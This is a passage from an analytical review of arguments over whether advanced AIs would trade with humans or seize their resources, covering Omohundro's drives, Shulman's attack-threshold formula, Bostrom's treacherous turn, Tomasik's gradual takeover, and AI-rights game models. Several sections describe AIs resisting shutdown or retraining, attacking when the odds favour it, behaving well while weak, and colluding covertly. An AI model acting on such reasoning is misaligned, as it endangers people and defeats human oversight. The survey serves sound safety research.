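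Yudkowsky thought *k* could be far above 1 for an AI able to redesign its own mind. He also described a rival view in which *k* stays only slightly above 1, so one AI matters little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and most progress in AI comes from that economy. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

How large an AI would have to be to compete with everybody else depends partly on how well people can combine their thinking. Seven billion human brains perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations a second in total, assuming 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second. Yudkowsky argued that a total of this kind greatly overstates what civilisation can apply to a problem, because people communicate slowly, repeat each other's work and cannot copy what a colleague has learned. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then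 world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by voting. The team was much better than its average member, but nowhere near 50,000 times better.

This is an objection to the capability claim itself, and it affects Hall's numbers. Hall treated 30,000 researchers as 30,000 times as productive as one. If a field's output grew only with the square root of its size, 30,000 researchers would achieve about 173 times as much as one, and an AI that spent all its effort on research would need the ability of about 173 researchers to keep up, rather than 30,000. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody knows how output actually grows with size. An AI that runs as many copies would also have to spend some effort on coordination, though probably less than people do.

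The argument is much stronger for thinking than for making things. A chess team needs no suppliers, but an AI that could out-think a committee of engineers would still need mines, power stations and machines to build its designs.

### Why almost any goal calls for resources

So far the dispute has been about what an AI could do. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked what it would try to do. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. An AI with these drives would try, among other things, to improve itself, protect itself and its goals from interference, and acquire resources.

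Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot whose only final goal is to win chess games. He warned that it would resist being unplugged, because it could win no more games once switched off. It would also seek more of the basic resources, which he listed as space, time, free energy and matter. More computing power would let it search further ahead, and money would buy chess books and tutors.

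The reason applies well beyond chess. An agent with extra resources can still carry out every plan it had before, and some new ones. If getting and keeping the resources has no downside, its best plan can't get worse, and for most goals it gets better. Exceptions include goals that need very little, a goal of owning nothing, and cases where acquiring resources attracts unwelcome attention.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar but more conditional argument. If money, computing power, infrastructure and skilled labour would help an AI with its objectives, then an AI that plans well will act accordingly. The paper argues that these resources are useful for a very wide range of objectives. People supply most of the skilled labour, so an AI that needed it would have some reason to keep people alive and working.

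Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways an AI can get resources from others. The chess robot's goal gives it no reason to prefer one of these to another, except for their effects on chess. This directly challenges the claim that AI systems have reason to cooperate with people, and it also explains why an AI can be dangerous without hating anyone.

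Omohundro thought there was hope of solving the problem. He wanted designers to give AIs cooperative goals, and he wanted laws and enforcement like those that usually stop human sociopaths from doing harm. Such laws make theft a worse option than trade, but only if the police are more powerful than the thief.

He also looked for reasons why a strong agent might leave a weaker one alone. His company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), published a talk summary suggesting that some weaker agents could coexist with stronger ones because certain problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, a small computer can encrypt a file so well that a far larger one cannot decrypt it in any reasonable time, provided that some widely believed but unproven mathematical assumptions hold. Encryption protects information much better than it protects physical resources such as farmland.

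*AI prediction case study 5* distinguishes the claim that an AI could turn out to have these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. Omohundro's case for the stronger claim relies on a theorem in economics. An agent with inconsistent preferences is open to exploitation. It can also waste its own resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. A self-improving AI should therefore make its preferences consistent, and will then behave as if it were maximising a single score, called a utility function.

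People are inconsistent too, and many have little desire to fix it. *AI prediction case study 5* counts people who do not seek self-improvement as evidence against the thesis and finds no real evidence in the 2008 paper that AIs would differ from them. That is a fair objection to "very likely". It matters less for an AI that companies train to pursue goals effectively, because the training has pushed it to use whatever helps.

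### When an attack would pay

Even an AI that would take everything if it could might not try, because an attack can fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compared an AI's expected outcome from cooperating with its expected outcome from attacking. An AI with a poor chance of winning is less able to harm people and has less reason to try. Shulman therefore found Omohundro's drives less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity than in one that certainly could.

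A formula makes the comparison exact, though the notation is not Shulman's. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, *W* the value it places on winning, *L* the value of losing and *C* the value of cooperating. An attack is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than *C* when

*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*),

provided that winning is worth more than losing. Take *L* = 0 and *W* = 100. If cooperation is worth 60, the attack pays only when the AI has a better than 60% chance of winning. If cooperation is worth 10, it pays at anything above 10%. An AI with a 30% chance would keep the peace in the first case and attack in the second.

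| Case | *W* | *C* | *L* | Attack pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is worth a lot | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Cooperation is worth little | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Cooperation is worth little and failure costs little | 100 | 10 | 8 | 2% |
| Cooperation is worth a lot and winning destroys useful human output | 70 | 60 | 0 | 86% |

The third row could describe an AI that expects people to replace it soon whatever it does. It has very little to lose, so even a small chance of success is enough. The last row describes an AI that depends on what people produce and would lose some of that by attacking them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analysed this case in detail.

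The last row also brings the capability claim into the calculation. While an AI needs human industry, it gains less from winning a war against people and more from trading with them. Building its own factories, as Yudkowsky expected, would reverse both effects and so lower the threshold. They would probably also improve its chance of winning. Both changes make an attack more attractive, and as *p* approaches 100%, peace lasts only if cooperation is worth about as much to the AI as victory.

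Shulman suggested two ways to reduce the risk if nobody can build a reliably safe AI. One is to build AIs whose demands people can satisfy with a small share of resources. Suppose people offer an AI a tenth of all resources, and having everything is worth 100 to it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer is worth 10. If their value to it grows with the square root of the amount, the offer is worth about 32, and the threshold for attacking rises from 10% to 32%. If a tenth is all it could use, the offer is worth 100 and the AI can't gain more by attacking.

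The other way is for people to commit to a settlement that leaves an AI with less to gain from aggression. The AI has to believe the commitment, because an offer of a tenth is worth very little if the AI expects people to withdraw it as soon as they safely can. An AI could also make commitments. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro credited Shulman with the idea that an agent might change its goals so that it really wants to punish anyone who harms it, and then reveal this as a deterrent.

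Shulman's analysis supports the cooperation claim for an AI that might lose a fight and gains enough from peace, but the protection claim holds only if those conditions last.

### Cooperation while weak

The formula treats the choice as one the AI makes once, but an AI that expects to grow stronger can wait. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to it, losing 0 and permanent cooperation 10, and that its chance of winning is 30% now but will be 95% in a few years. Attacking now has an expected value of 30, which is better than cooperating forever, but attacking later has an expected value of 95, so the AI cooperates until then. It would attack now only if it thought the chance of losing everything while it waited, for example by being shut down, was more than about 68%.

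In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described an AI that behaves cooperatively while it is weak but stops, possibly without warning, once it is strong enough to get what it wants without people's consent. He called this change the treacherous turn.

Bostrom argued against testing an AI by confining it and releasing it if it behaves well. A misaligned AI that understood its situation would also behave well, because it would want people to release it, so good behaviour does not distinguish it from an aligned one. A more intelligent AI would presumably understand this better, and its record might improve as it became more dangerous. The same problem applies to a long record of honest trade, which is evidence that honest dealing has been worthwhile for the AI so far, but much weaker evidence about what the AI would do with better options.

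The turn doesn't have to involve deception. Bostrom imagined an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be helpful, so the AI gives good answers and earns the sponsor money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. The AI never hid anything or changed its goal, and it was helpful only while that was the best method available. An AI that trades with people only because trade serves its goals would similarly have reason to stop if it found a better method.

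Of the replies in this period, Bostrom's weakens the protection claim most, without disputing that weak AIs have reason to cooperate. The likelihood of a treacherous turn is harder to judge. A deliberate one requires an AI that has goals in conflict with people's, plans far ahead, judges its own strength correctly and conceals its intentions while it is least skilled at doing so. An AI that overestimated itself might attack too soon and give people a warning. It would be more informative to watch an AI that believed it could safely take something valuable and did not know that anyone was checking.

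## Intelligence as a property of the whole society, 2016 to 2020

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both imagined an AI that starts out weaker than human society and later outgrows it. Magnus Vinding thought such stories compare the AI with the wrong thing. In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024), he argued that most of what people call human intelligence is the work of a whole society, so an AI as clever as one person would be nowhere near able to replace what people do together.

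### Thirty people and thirty chimpanzees

Vinding takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had reached much the same definition after collecting 70 others. As Sotala explains in his review of the book, this makes a person's intelligence depend on tools of several kinds:

- cognitive tools, such as the brain's specialised processes for recognising faces and handling language
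- anatomical tools, such as vocal cords
- physical tools, in the ordinary sense
- cultural tools, meaning the language, ideas and ways of thinking that people learn from others
- societal tools, such as the manufacturers and delivery companies that bring someone a laptop

A better brain directly improves only the cognitive tools.

People who expect a powerful AI to dominate humans often compare humans with chimpanzees. As *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes it, humans are a bit like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and now control what happens to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky used this comparison in 2017 against François Chollet, an AI researcher who had argued that an intelligence explosion was implausible.

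Vinding thought the comparison overstated the role of individual brains. He wrote that thirty humans on their own would rule the Earth about as little as thirty chimpanzees. A lone human can't read, write or build a computer either. Humans do have a much greater capacity to accumulate information, mainly through language, and millions of them cooperate by using it.

Vinding (2020) developed the point in the essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, which named two abilities that humans have and chimpanzees lack entirely: symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves on. Both developed over thousands of years of human culture, long after the ancestors of the two species had separated. Vinding called them steps from zero to one, which nobody can take twice. An AI might improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some.

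Vinding's account explains well how humans became powerful, but it doesn't show that individual ability matters little. Thirty chimpanzees raised in a city would not become engineers, even with a good education. Some difference in individual brains determined which species could build a technological society, and a difference that has little effect in a group of thirty can have enormous effects among millions. AIs may have similar advantages, since they can copy themselves and pass on exactly what they have learned. *AGIs as collectives* suggests treating both humanity and a large group of cooperating AIs as single intelligences. If that is right, Vinding's explanation of how humans overtook chimpanzees may also describe how AIs could overtake humans.

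Improvements that merely extend what people can already do may also be decisive. In the same essay, Vinding used chess ratings to argue that the range of human ability is wide. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human player ever reached 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600, so the best human is much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. But a player who is 700 points behind can expect to score only about 1.5% of the available points. A gap of that size would matter a great deal if people and an AI were ever in conflict.

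### Machines that already improve machines

Arguments for a fast takeoff usually rely on recursive self-improvement. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, a 2020 essay excerpted from the book, Vinding replied that technology has always developed this way. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and many of those tools already do things no human could, such as the calculations behind a new chip.

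Vinding's main example came from Ramez Naam, a software engineer who in 2010 described Intel as a superintelligence that improves itself. Intel's people and computers design faster chips. Those chips go into the computers that help design the next ones, so the computers can run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the engineers' work. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Vinding added that even companies this large are only a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it completely.

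The comparison with Intel has a weakness, because the engineers kept thinking at the same speed however fast their computers became. An AI that could do the engineers' work would remove that limit. Vinding answered that other limits would soon replace it. With a million times as many agents writing software, hardware and energy would limit progress, and improving those means improving the whole economy. In his view, whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can.

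The answer depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model this by separating an intelligence sector, which can grow as fast as computing, from a physical sector, which cannot. They combine the two in a formula that economists often use. With *T* for thinking and *P* for physical resources, and equal weight on each, output is

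*Y* = (½*T*^*r* + ½*P*^*r*)^(1/*r*).

The number *r* sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(*T* × *P*). The table below shows what happens if thinking increases a millionfold and physical resources stay the same. The figures are an illustration, not Kording and Marinescu's estimates.

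| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 14 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

Vinding is right that the rest of the economy would hold the AI back if the value is 0.5, but badly wrong if it is 1. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) also includes the strength of bottlenecks among the three things that determine how much AI speeds up research in a field, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them. All three could easily differ between, say, software design and cancer drugs.

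The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the best-known philosophical defences of rapid self-improvement fail because they assume growth that they have not shown to be likely. But Vinding's scepticism also depends on assuming that thinking is, and will remain, a poor substitute for physical resources. He supported this assumption with recent trends in economic growth and hardware, both from a period when people still did most of the thinking.

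### Wages or self-improvement

An AI can both improve itself and buy from others. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman worked out how it would divide its effort between the two. He started from the point that self-improvement leads to a single dominant AI only if it is the fastest route to progress, a condition that arguments for a fast solo takeoff tend to skip. If an AI could improve faster by trading, its progress would be tied to that of the wider economy.

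In Hoffman's model, an AI needs software, which it can best write for itself, and hardware, which it has to buy. Call the amounts *S* and *H*, and suppose that its intelligence depends on *S*^α × *H*^β, where α and β say how much each input matters. The AI spends a share *A* of its effort on its own software and the rest on paid work, and it uses the pay to buy hardware. The share that makes it more intelligent fastest is

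*A* = α / (α + β).

The AI spends half its effort earning money if software and hardware matter equally, and three quarters if hardware matters three times as much as software.

The price of hardware does not affect this split. When hardware gets cheaper, an hour of paid work buys more of it. But the AI also owns more hardware by then, so each extra unit raises its intelligence by a smaller proportion, and in this model the two effects cancel out. The same holds if the AI's wages rise because the economy is growing.

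An AI in this model never stops trading, largely because Hoffman assumed it could not make hardware. The model also doesn't specify who sells the hardware, so a chip firm run by other AIs would do just as well as one run by people. The AI might not even have to work for its hardware, since Hoffman also considered a project that borrows money to buy it. If software and hardware have equal weights, then once the loans buy as much hardware as the AI could have earned by working full time, the AI does best to spend all its effort on self-improvement. It then still depends on the economy but no longer does any work for customers.

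Hoffman thought a single winner was unlikely if projects shared their software advances or licensed them for a fee, because anyone could then put together an AI close to the best. If the leading projects kept their advances secret, one of them might get far ahead.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Even an AI that could buy every chip would still lack people's tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example that he could ride a bicycle but could not explain how he kept his balance.

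Vinding argued that most of what people do in the economy depends on knowledge like this, from turning the right knobs and handles on an oil rig to reading other people's faces. Even extensive writing on a subject leaves out more than it covers. Nobody can deduce the rest from a few principles, so people learn it through trial and error, and some of it exists only in the way a group works together. Vinding concluded that any system that aims to expand the economy has to work with this know-how.

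An AI that took over an oil rig with complete manuals and drawings might still not know that a particular valve sticks in cold weather, or which of two gauges the crew has learned to ignore. Greater intelligence would help it find out, but it would have to do so on the rig, where mistakes are expensive. Asking the crew would be much easier. Vinding's claim that AI systems have reason to cooperate with people is strongest in cases like this.

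Sotala assessed the argument in 2017 and found it compelling, but less so than it might have been a few years earlier. He thought that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which machines were rapidly getting better at. Computers already outperformed people at recognising faces, were starting to match them at interpreting emotional expressions, and could recognise rare medical syndromes from facial patterns. An AI system from DeepMind had recently improved the efficiency of power use in Google's data centres by 15%, even though Google already had every reason to optimise them heavily.

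The examples vary in strength. Identifying a face isn't the skill Vinding had in mind, though interpreting an expression is closer. Data centres were also a favourable place to start, because sensors already recorded much of their activity.

Sotala expected companies to make other places more like data centres. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had said that his firm knew where its system lacked information and might ask Google to install more sensors. Better pattern recognition makes data more valuable, so companies collect more of it, which makes further improvements in pattern recognition worthwhile. Sotala also expected companies to rebuild their operations to suit the AI. In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm had arranged the goods in an order that made little sense to people, and workers followed a computer's directions to find them.

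So an AI can get around tacit knowledge without learning it. A warehouse worker may know from long experience where everything is, but that knowledge is no use in a building where a computer decides where things go. People make these changes themselves, because the changes are profitable. On Sotala's account, ordinary business could gradually remove an AI's need for human know-how without the AI planning it.

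### How Sotala's predictions have fared

Sotala's view that machines can learn tacit skills has held up well. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody could write down as instructions. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may well have been right about the instructions, but developers produced much of the driving ability by training software on recorded driving.

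Lowney also discusses the sociologist Harry Collins, who thought that the tacit knowledge that can't be reduced is held collectively. That is closer to Vinding's point about customs and organisation, and success at driving is weaker evidence against it, because driving requires coping with other road users but not knowing how an oil company really makes its decisions.

Sotala overestimated how much labelled data machines would need. He cited a rule of thumb from a 2016 textbook that a system needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and they can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples. But they still need an enormous amount of text for training, and there is no comparable record of what workers do with their hands on an oil rig.

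Automation has continued, but at least two of the firms he cited as reorganising themselves did not get as far as he expected. He said Uber wanted to replace its drivers with self-driving cars, but it sold its self-driving division in 2020, and other companies put driverless taxis on the road. Foxconn, which he said was fully automating its factories, still employs hundreds of thousands of people.

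Sotala's prediction about timing is the most in doubt. He assumed that several decades of automation would come before AI of human-level generality, and concluded that by then little of the know-how needed to run an economy would exist only in people's heads. If such AI arrives within the next few years, companies will have had only about one decade to automate. The first very capable AIs would then depend more on human know-how than he expected. But they would also be better than the machines of 2017 at learning from people, by asking questions or watching them work, so the dependence might not last long.

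### Trading with faster minds

Hall had expected a community of AIs to end up dealing mainly with each other. Sotala illustrated why with the example of a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and wants to hire someone for an hour's mental work. Another digital mind of the same speed would finish in 3.6 seconds, which would feel to the client like an hour. A person would take an hour, which would feel to the client like 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

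The difference in speed also limits what the person can charge. If the digital worker costs $1,000 an hour to run, 3.6 seconds of its time costs $1. To be cheaper, the person would have to charge less than $1 for the whole hour's work, and the client would still have to wait.

Sotala noted that an AI's speed advantage applies only to purely mental work, so an AI that needed something manufactured might as well order it from people. If a machine part takes ten days to make and ship, an hour of human paperwork adds only about 0.4% to the wait.

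Sotala still concluded that AIs might trade with people at first and later mostly with one another, until they had little use for humans. Depending on how long this shift took, it might look no different from the sudden takeoff that Vinding doubted. One commenter on the post thought this didn't take the exception seriously enough, arguing that slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades if progress relied heavily on physical experiments. The objection holds as long as factories remain slow and people run them, and the debate of 2025 and 2026 is largely about how long that will last.

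### Losing control slowly

Vinding wanted people to pay less attention to a single machine that suddenly takes over and more to broader changes in culture and institutions. He did not think his argument was a reason for complacency about AI, but it can sound reassuring because it implies that AIs would have to match human society before they could wipe it out.

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguished a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI completely dominate the world, from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. An AI could have a major strategic advantage without being able to run a chip factory, because destroying something usually takes less than building it. The AI would lose a great deal by using that advantage, which gives it a reason for restraint, but only if it cares about what it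 would lose and judges the loss correctly.

Vadim Kosoy expected an AI to cooperate only until it had a better alternative, and he warned in a comment on Sotala's 2017 post that this might not take long. He pointed out that nobody knows how intelligence scales, so a single AI might be far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population. An AI would also have access to humanity's accumulated knowledge, so thirty humans cut off from everything their ancestors learned are a poor model for it.

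Kosoy also thought that an AI could take control by taking part in society. Some people have vastly more power than others, and an AI with enough charisma and political skill might become a world leader, or even an object of religious devotion. It could then secretly prepare to make humanity obsolete. The AI would get its power from human society, much as Vinding said it would have to, and people would give it most of that power willingly.

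In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik largely agreed with Vinding that AIs need others, but still thought people could lose control. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, as an AI whose makers never had to trade with other developers of Go programs. Tomasik replied that Go is a very simple world, and that an AI with real tasks will benefit from services like Google search, which no small system could reproduce. He added that simple AIs will for a long time need people to provide electricity, cooling, buildings and even national defence.

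But he thought that many takeoffs would get out of control "softly though inexorably". Machines might first become valuable trading partners, and soon they might be so productive that they put people out of business. Their growing wealth from trade would bring political influence, until they controlled the world. An AI would not have to leave the economy or attack anyone for this to happen.

Tomasik's historical comparisons had very different endings. The United States came out of the Second World War with outsized military, economic and cultural influence, but it did not kill everyone else. He thought AIs with very different values, or AIs that grew too quickly to need trade with the rest of the world, might behave more like the Europeans who slaughtered Native Americans. A slow takeoff reduces the danger from rapid growth but not the danger from different values.

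Another commenter on Sotala's post was more hopeful about AIs that develop together. The commenter argued that by the time a dangerous AI began to improve itself, others would already have made the easy improvements, and specialised AIs, perhaps in every computer, could police it. The dangerous AI would also have to spend most of its resources on improving and testing new versions of itself. This could plausibly stop one AI from breaking away from the rest, but it would not help prevent the outcome Tomasik described, in which the AIs that control the world are the ones already doing most of its business.

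## The dispute over whether trade and legal rights would protect people, 2022 to 2025

Tomasik expected AIs to take control of the world through ordinary business. Others thought that ordinary business, under the right laws, could keep people safe even from AIs that care nothing about them, which is the strongest form of the protection claim. Its defenders proposed giving AIs legal rights, and critics replied that a strong enough AI would do better by taking what people have.

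### Legal freedom for a paperclip maker

Most plans for dealing with a misaligned AI try to restrain it. One research programme, AI control, aims to stop such an AI from getting around safety measures or escaping. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett suggested that people could instead give AI agents the autonomy they ask for. Over time, AIs would get many of the legal rights of adult humans, such as the right to own themselves and the right to make contracts.

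Barnett's example is an AI about as capable as a person, whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It could steal to get them, but if people caught it, they would lock it up or switch it off, and it would make no more. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. It therefore expects to get more paperclips by obeying the law, even though it doesn't care about the law itself. Barnett conceded that this reasoning would fail for an AI that wanted to steal as an end in itself, but he thought such goals would be rare.

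He also relied on a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties go to war because bargaining breaks down. Conflicting aims are not enough to cause a war, since a deal that avoids the damage can leave both sides better off.

One critic replied that Barnett's reasoning can also favor breaking the law. The AI gets more paperclips with property than without it, but it might get more still by owning property and secretly starting a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. The critic imagined an AI that would double its wealth if the people it dealt with died, but would have a 40% chance of getting caught. If it has 100 now and would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth after the crime is 120, so it expects to gain. To deter it with that penalty, the authorities would need at least an even chance of catching it.

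The kind of bargain Fearon describes would be extortion here, because people would be making concessions to the AI so that it didn't start a pandemic. Another AI could make the same demand soon afterward. An AI that could benefit from a secret attack also might not be able to threaten one openly.

Barnett answered that people will control the physical world for some time and would retaliate. Later, he argued, AIs could harm people more easily but would have less reason to, because people would no longer be in their way. He compared people's position then to that of hunter-gatherers today, who rarely obstruct modern people's plans. The comparison is not very reassuring, because farmers, loggers and miners have driven many hunter-gatherers off their land without seeing them as a threat. Barnett considered a similar worry, that AIs might harm people the way people harm wild animals by clearing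 forests. He thought people would do better than animals because they can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities.

The two also disagreed about why most people are honest. The critic thought people have a strong built-in wish to fit in, which an AI might lack. Barnett thought people are honest because cheating mostly fails, and that they start cheating when it works, as students did when ChatGPT could write their essays. If he is right, good incentives could keep an AI honest too. But his example also shows how quickly people can become dishonest when a new technology arrives before there are rules to deal with it.

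### A game between people and AIs

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein first circulated a more formal version of this argument in 2024. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider a moderately powerful AI that might escape human control but could also lose a fight.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of the owner's goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so the owner has reason to shut down or retrain the current AI. The AI can foresee this, which gives it reason to resist. Threatening to punish it for resisting adds little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

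In their game, people attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side can also ignore the other.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. People face the same payoffs. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

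A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose such a right gives an obedient AI 1,500 when people exploit it and leaves people 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, so the two sides don't fight. But if attacking a side that doesn't fight back brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. People would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving themselves less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. They could also take the right away once it became burdensome, and the AI would know that.

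Salib and Goldstein argue that the right to make contracts works better because both sides gain from using it. In their example of a sale, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side, but someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. Without courts, neither side trusts the other, and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by being honest.

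A contract can't directly stop a war, because if an AI promised not to overthrow humanity and then did so, no court would remain to enforce the promise. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a vaccine, and these can continue indefinitely, while an attack happens only once. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

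The AI would also need property rights, so that it could keep its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Corporations already have all these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to improve themselves, to reproduce or to keep their activities private, because an AI could use any of these to become much more dangerous.

They support the argument with studies of conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These studies are good evidence that trade can make people less willing to fight each other. But both sides in these studies were human, and neither could replace the other with copies of itself.

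### What the game assumes

Contract rights make peace possible in this game but don't guarantee it. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well.

How much trust peace requires depends on the value of trade. Let *V* be the total value of trade to the AI, and *q* the chance it gives to people choosing trade over attack. If the two sides choose once and for all, trading is worth *qV* to the AI, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Trading is better when

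*q* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

The AI has to be 99.9% sure that people will not attack if trade is worth 5,001, 50% sure if trade is worth 6,000, and about 17% sure if trade is worth 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. By giving up value that they could simply take, people would signal that they meant to keep the bargain. Salib and Goldstein also argue that early rights carry little risk, because people would unite to withdraw them if AIs did something frightening. But an AI can rely less on rights that are easier to withdraw.

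The model also ignores that later exchanges may count for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including this would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed, but that is true only if the value falls slowly. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which is more than 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. That is a fall of about 20% a year with one exchange a day, or about 3% a year with one a week. If the value falls faster, no number of exchanges is enough. These rates are only illustrative, like the payoffs, but the fall in value could easily represent a real risk, such as the chance that people cancel the rights or that the AI stops needing human work.

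The model gives an AI that attacks late the same total as one that attacks at once, 5,000, as if the late attacker lost everything it had earned from trade. The paper's appendix has a smaller, three-round game in which an exchange is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. Trading in all three rounds brings 12, which beats the 10 from attacking. But if the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, it would have 18 by attacking in the last. That strategy is very close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and the model excludes it by assumption. The assumption makes no difference in an endless series, where there is always more to gain from future trade, but it matters once the AI expects trade to end.

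The most important assumption is that the winner earns nothing after winning. Salib and Goldstein describe the prize as a share of the limited value that exists today, but an AI that had won could use what it seized to produce more. If it then earned 2 a round by itself, compared with 3 by trading, trade would need 5,000 rounds instead of 1,667 to overtake attack. If it earned 3 or more by itself, trade would never catch up.

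Salib and Goldstein consider how legal rights could backfire. An AI might use its earnings to become so strong that it neither needed nor feared people, who would then lose a war they might have won earlier. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also base penalties on how much an offence helped an AI escape human control, rather than on the harm it had done so far. Such penalties could work because an AI with property has something to lose.

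They conclude that rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack. If researchers could keep such an AI under control, that assumption would be wrong, and giving the AI money would create a new danger.

### Many AIs in one society

The game has two players, all people and all AIs. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* instead starts from a society with many kinds of AI, each with its own goals, and recommends bringing them into the voluntary institutions that people already have. Much as Vinding did, the chapter describes civilisation as already a superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of many specialists. An AI that is a small player in this system has a stake in its rules because they let it use others' work for its own goals.

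The model for this approach is the United States Constitution. The framers did not expect to find perfect rulers, so they gave each institution limited powers and set them against one another. The chapter argues that people likewise can't make sure every AI has good goals, but may be able to stop any one AI from becoming dominant. It also warns that even the prospect of a dominant AI is dangerous, because countries with nuclear weapons would have reason to strike before a rival finished building it.

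Foresight Institute also gives a reason to doubt that human institutions would work for AIs. No contract covers everything, and people rely on reputation and shame to fill the gaps. People's emotions also tend to give them away when they lie, whereas AIs might be able to fake their motives without limit. The chapter describes a study in which an AI had inside information about Microsoft that it was not allowed to reveal. It warned another AI in what looked to people like a remark about the weather. AIs that can make secret agreements may not keep one another in check, just as a constitution doesn't work if the branches of government are secretly on the same side.

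### Why people don't trade with ants

A common objection to proposals like these is that AIs would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. She thought it was broadly wrong to say that ants have nothing people want, or that people could simply take it if they did. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning narrow cracks or keeping other insects away, and people could give them sugar in return. People would also gain from an agreement that kept ants out of their kitchens. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so an inability to communicate would not prevent trade between them.

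Grace also thought that the remark about ants treats trade as only a swap of existing things, which the stronger party could always steal instead. But trade also leads to work that nobody would otherwise do, such as ants cleaning cracks, and raiding their nest wouldn't get that work done.

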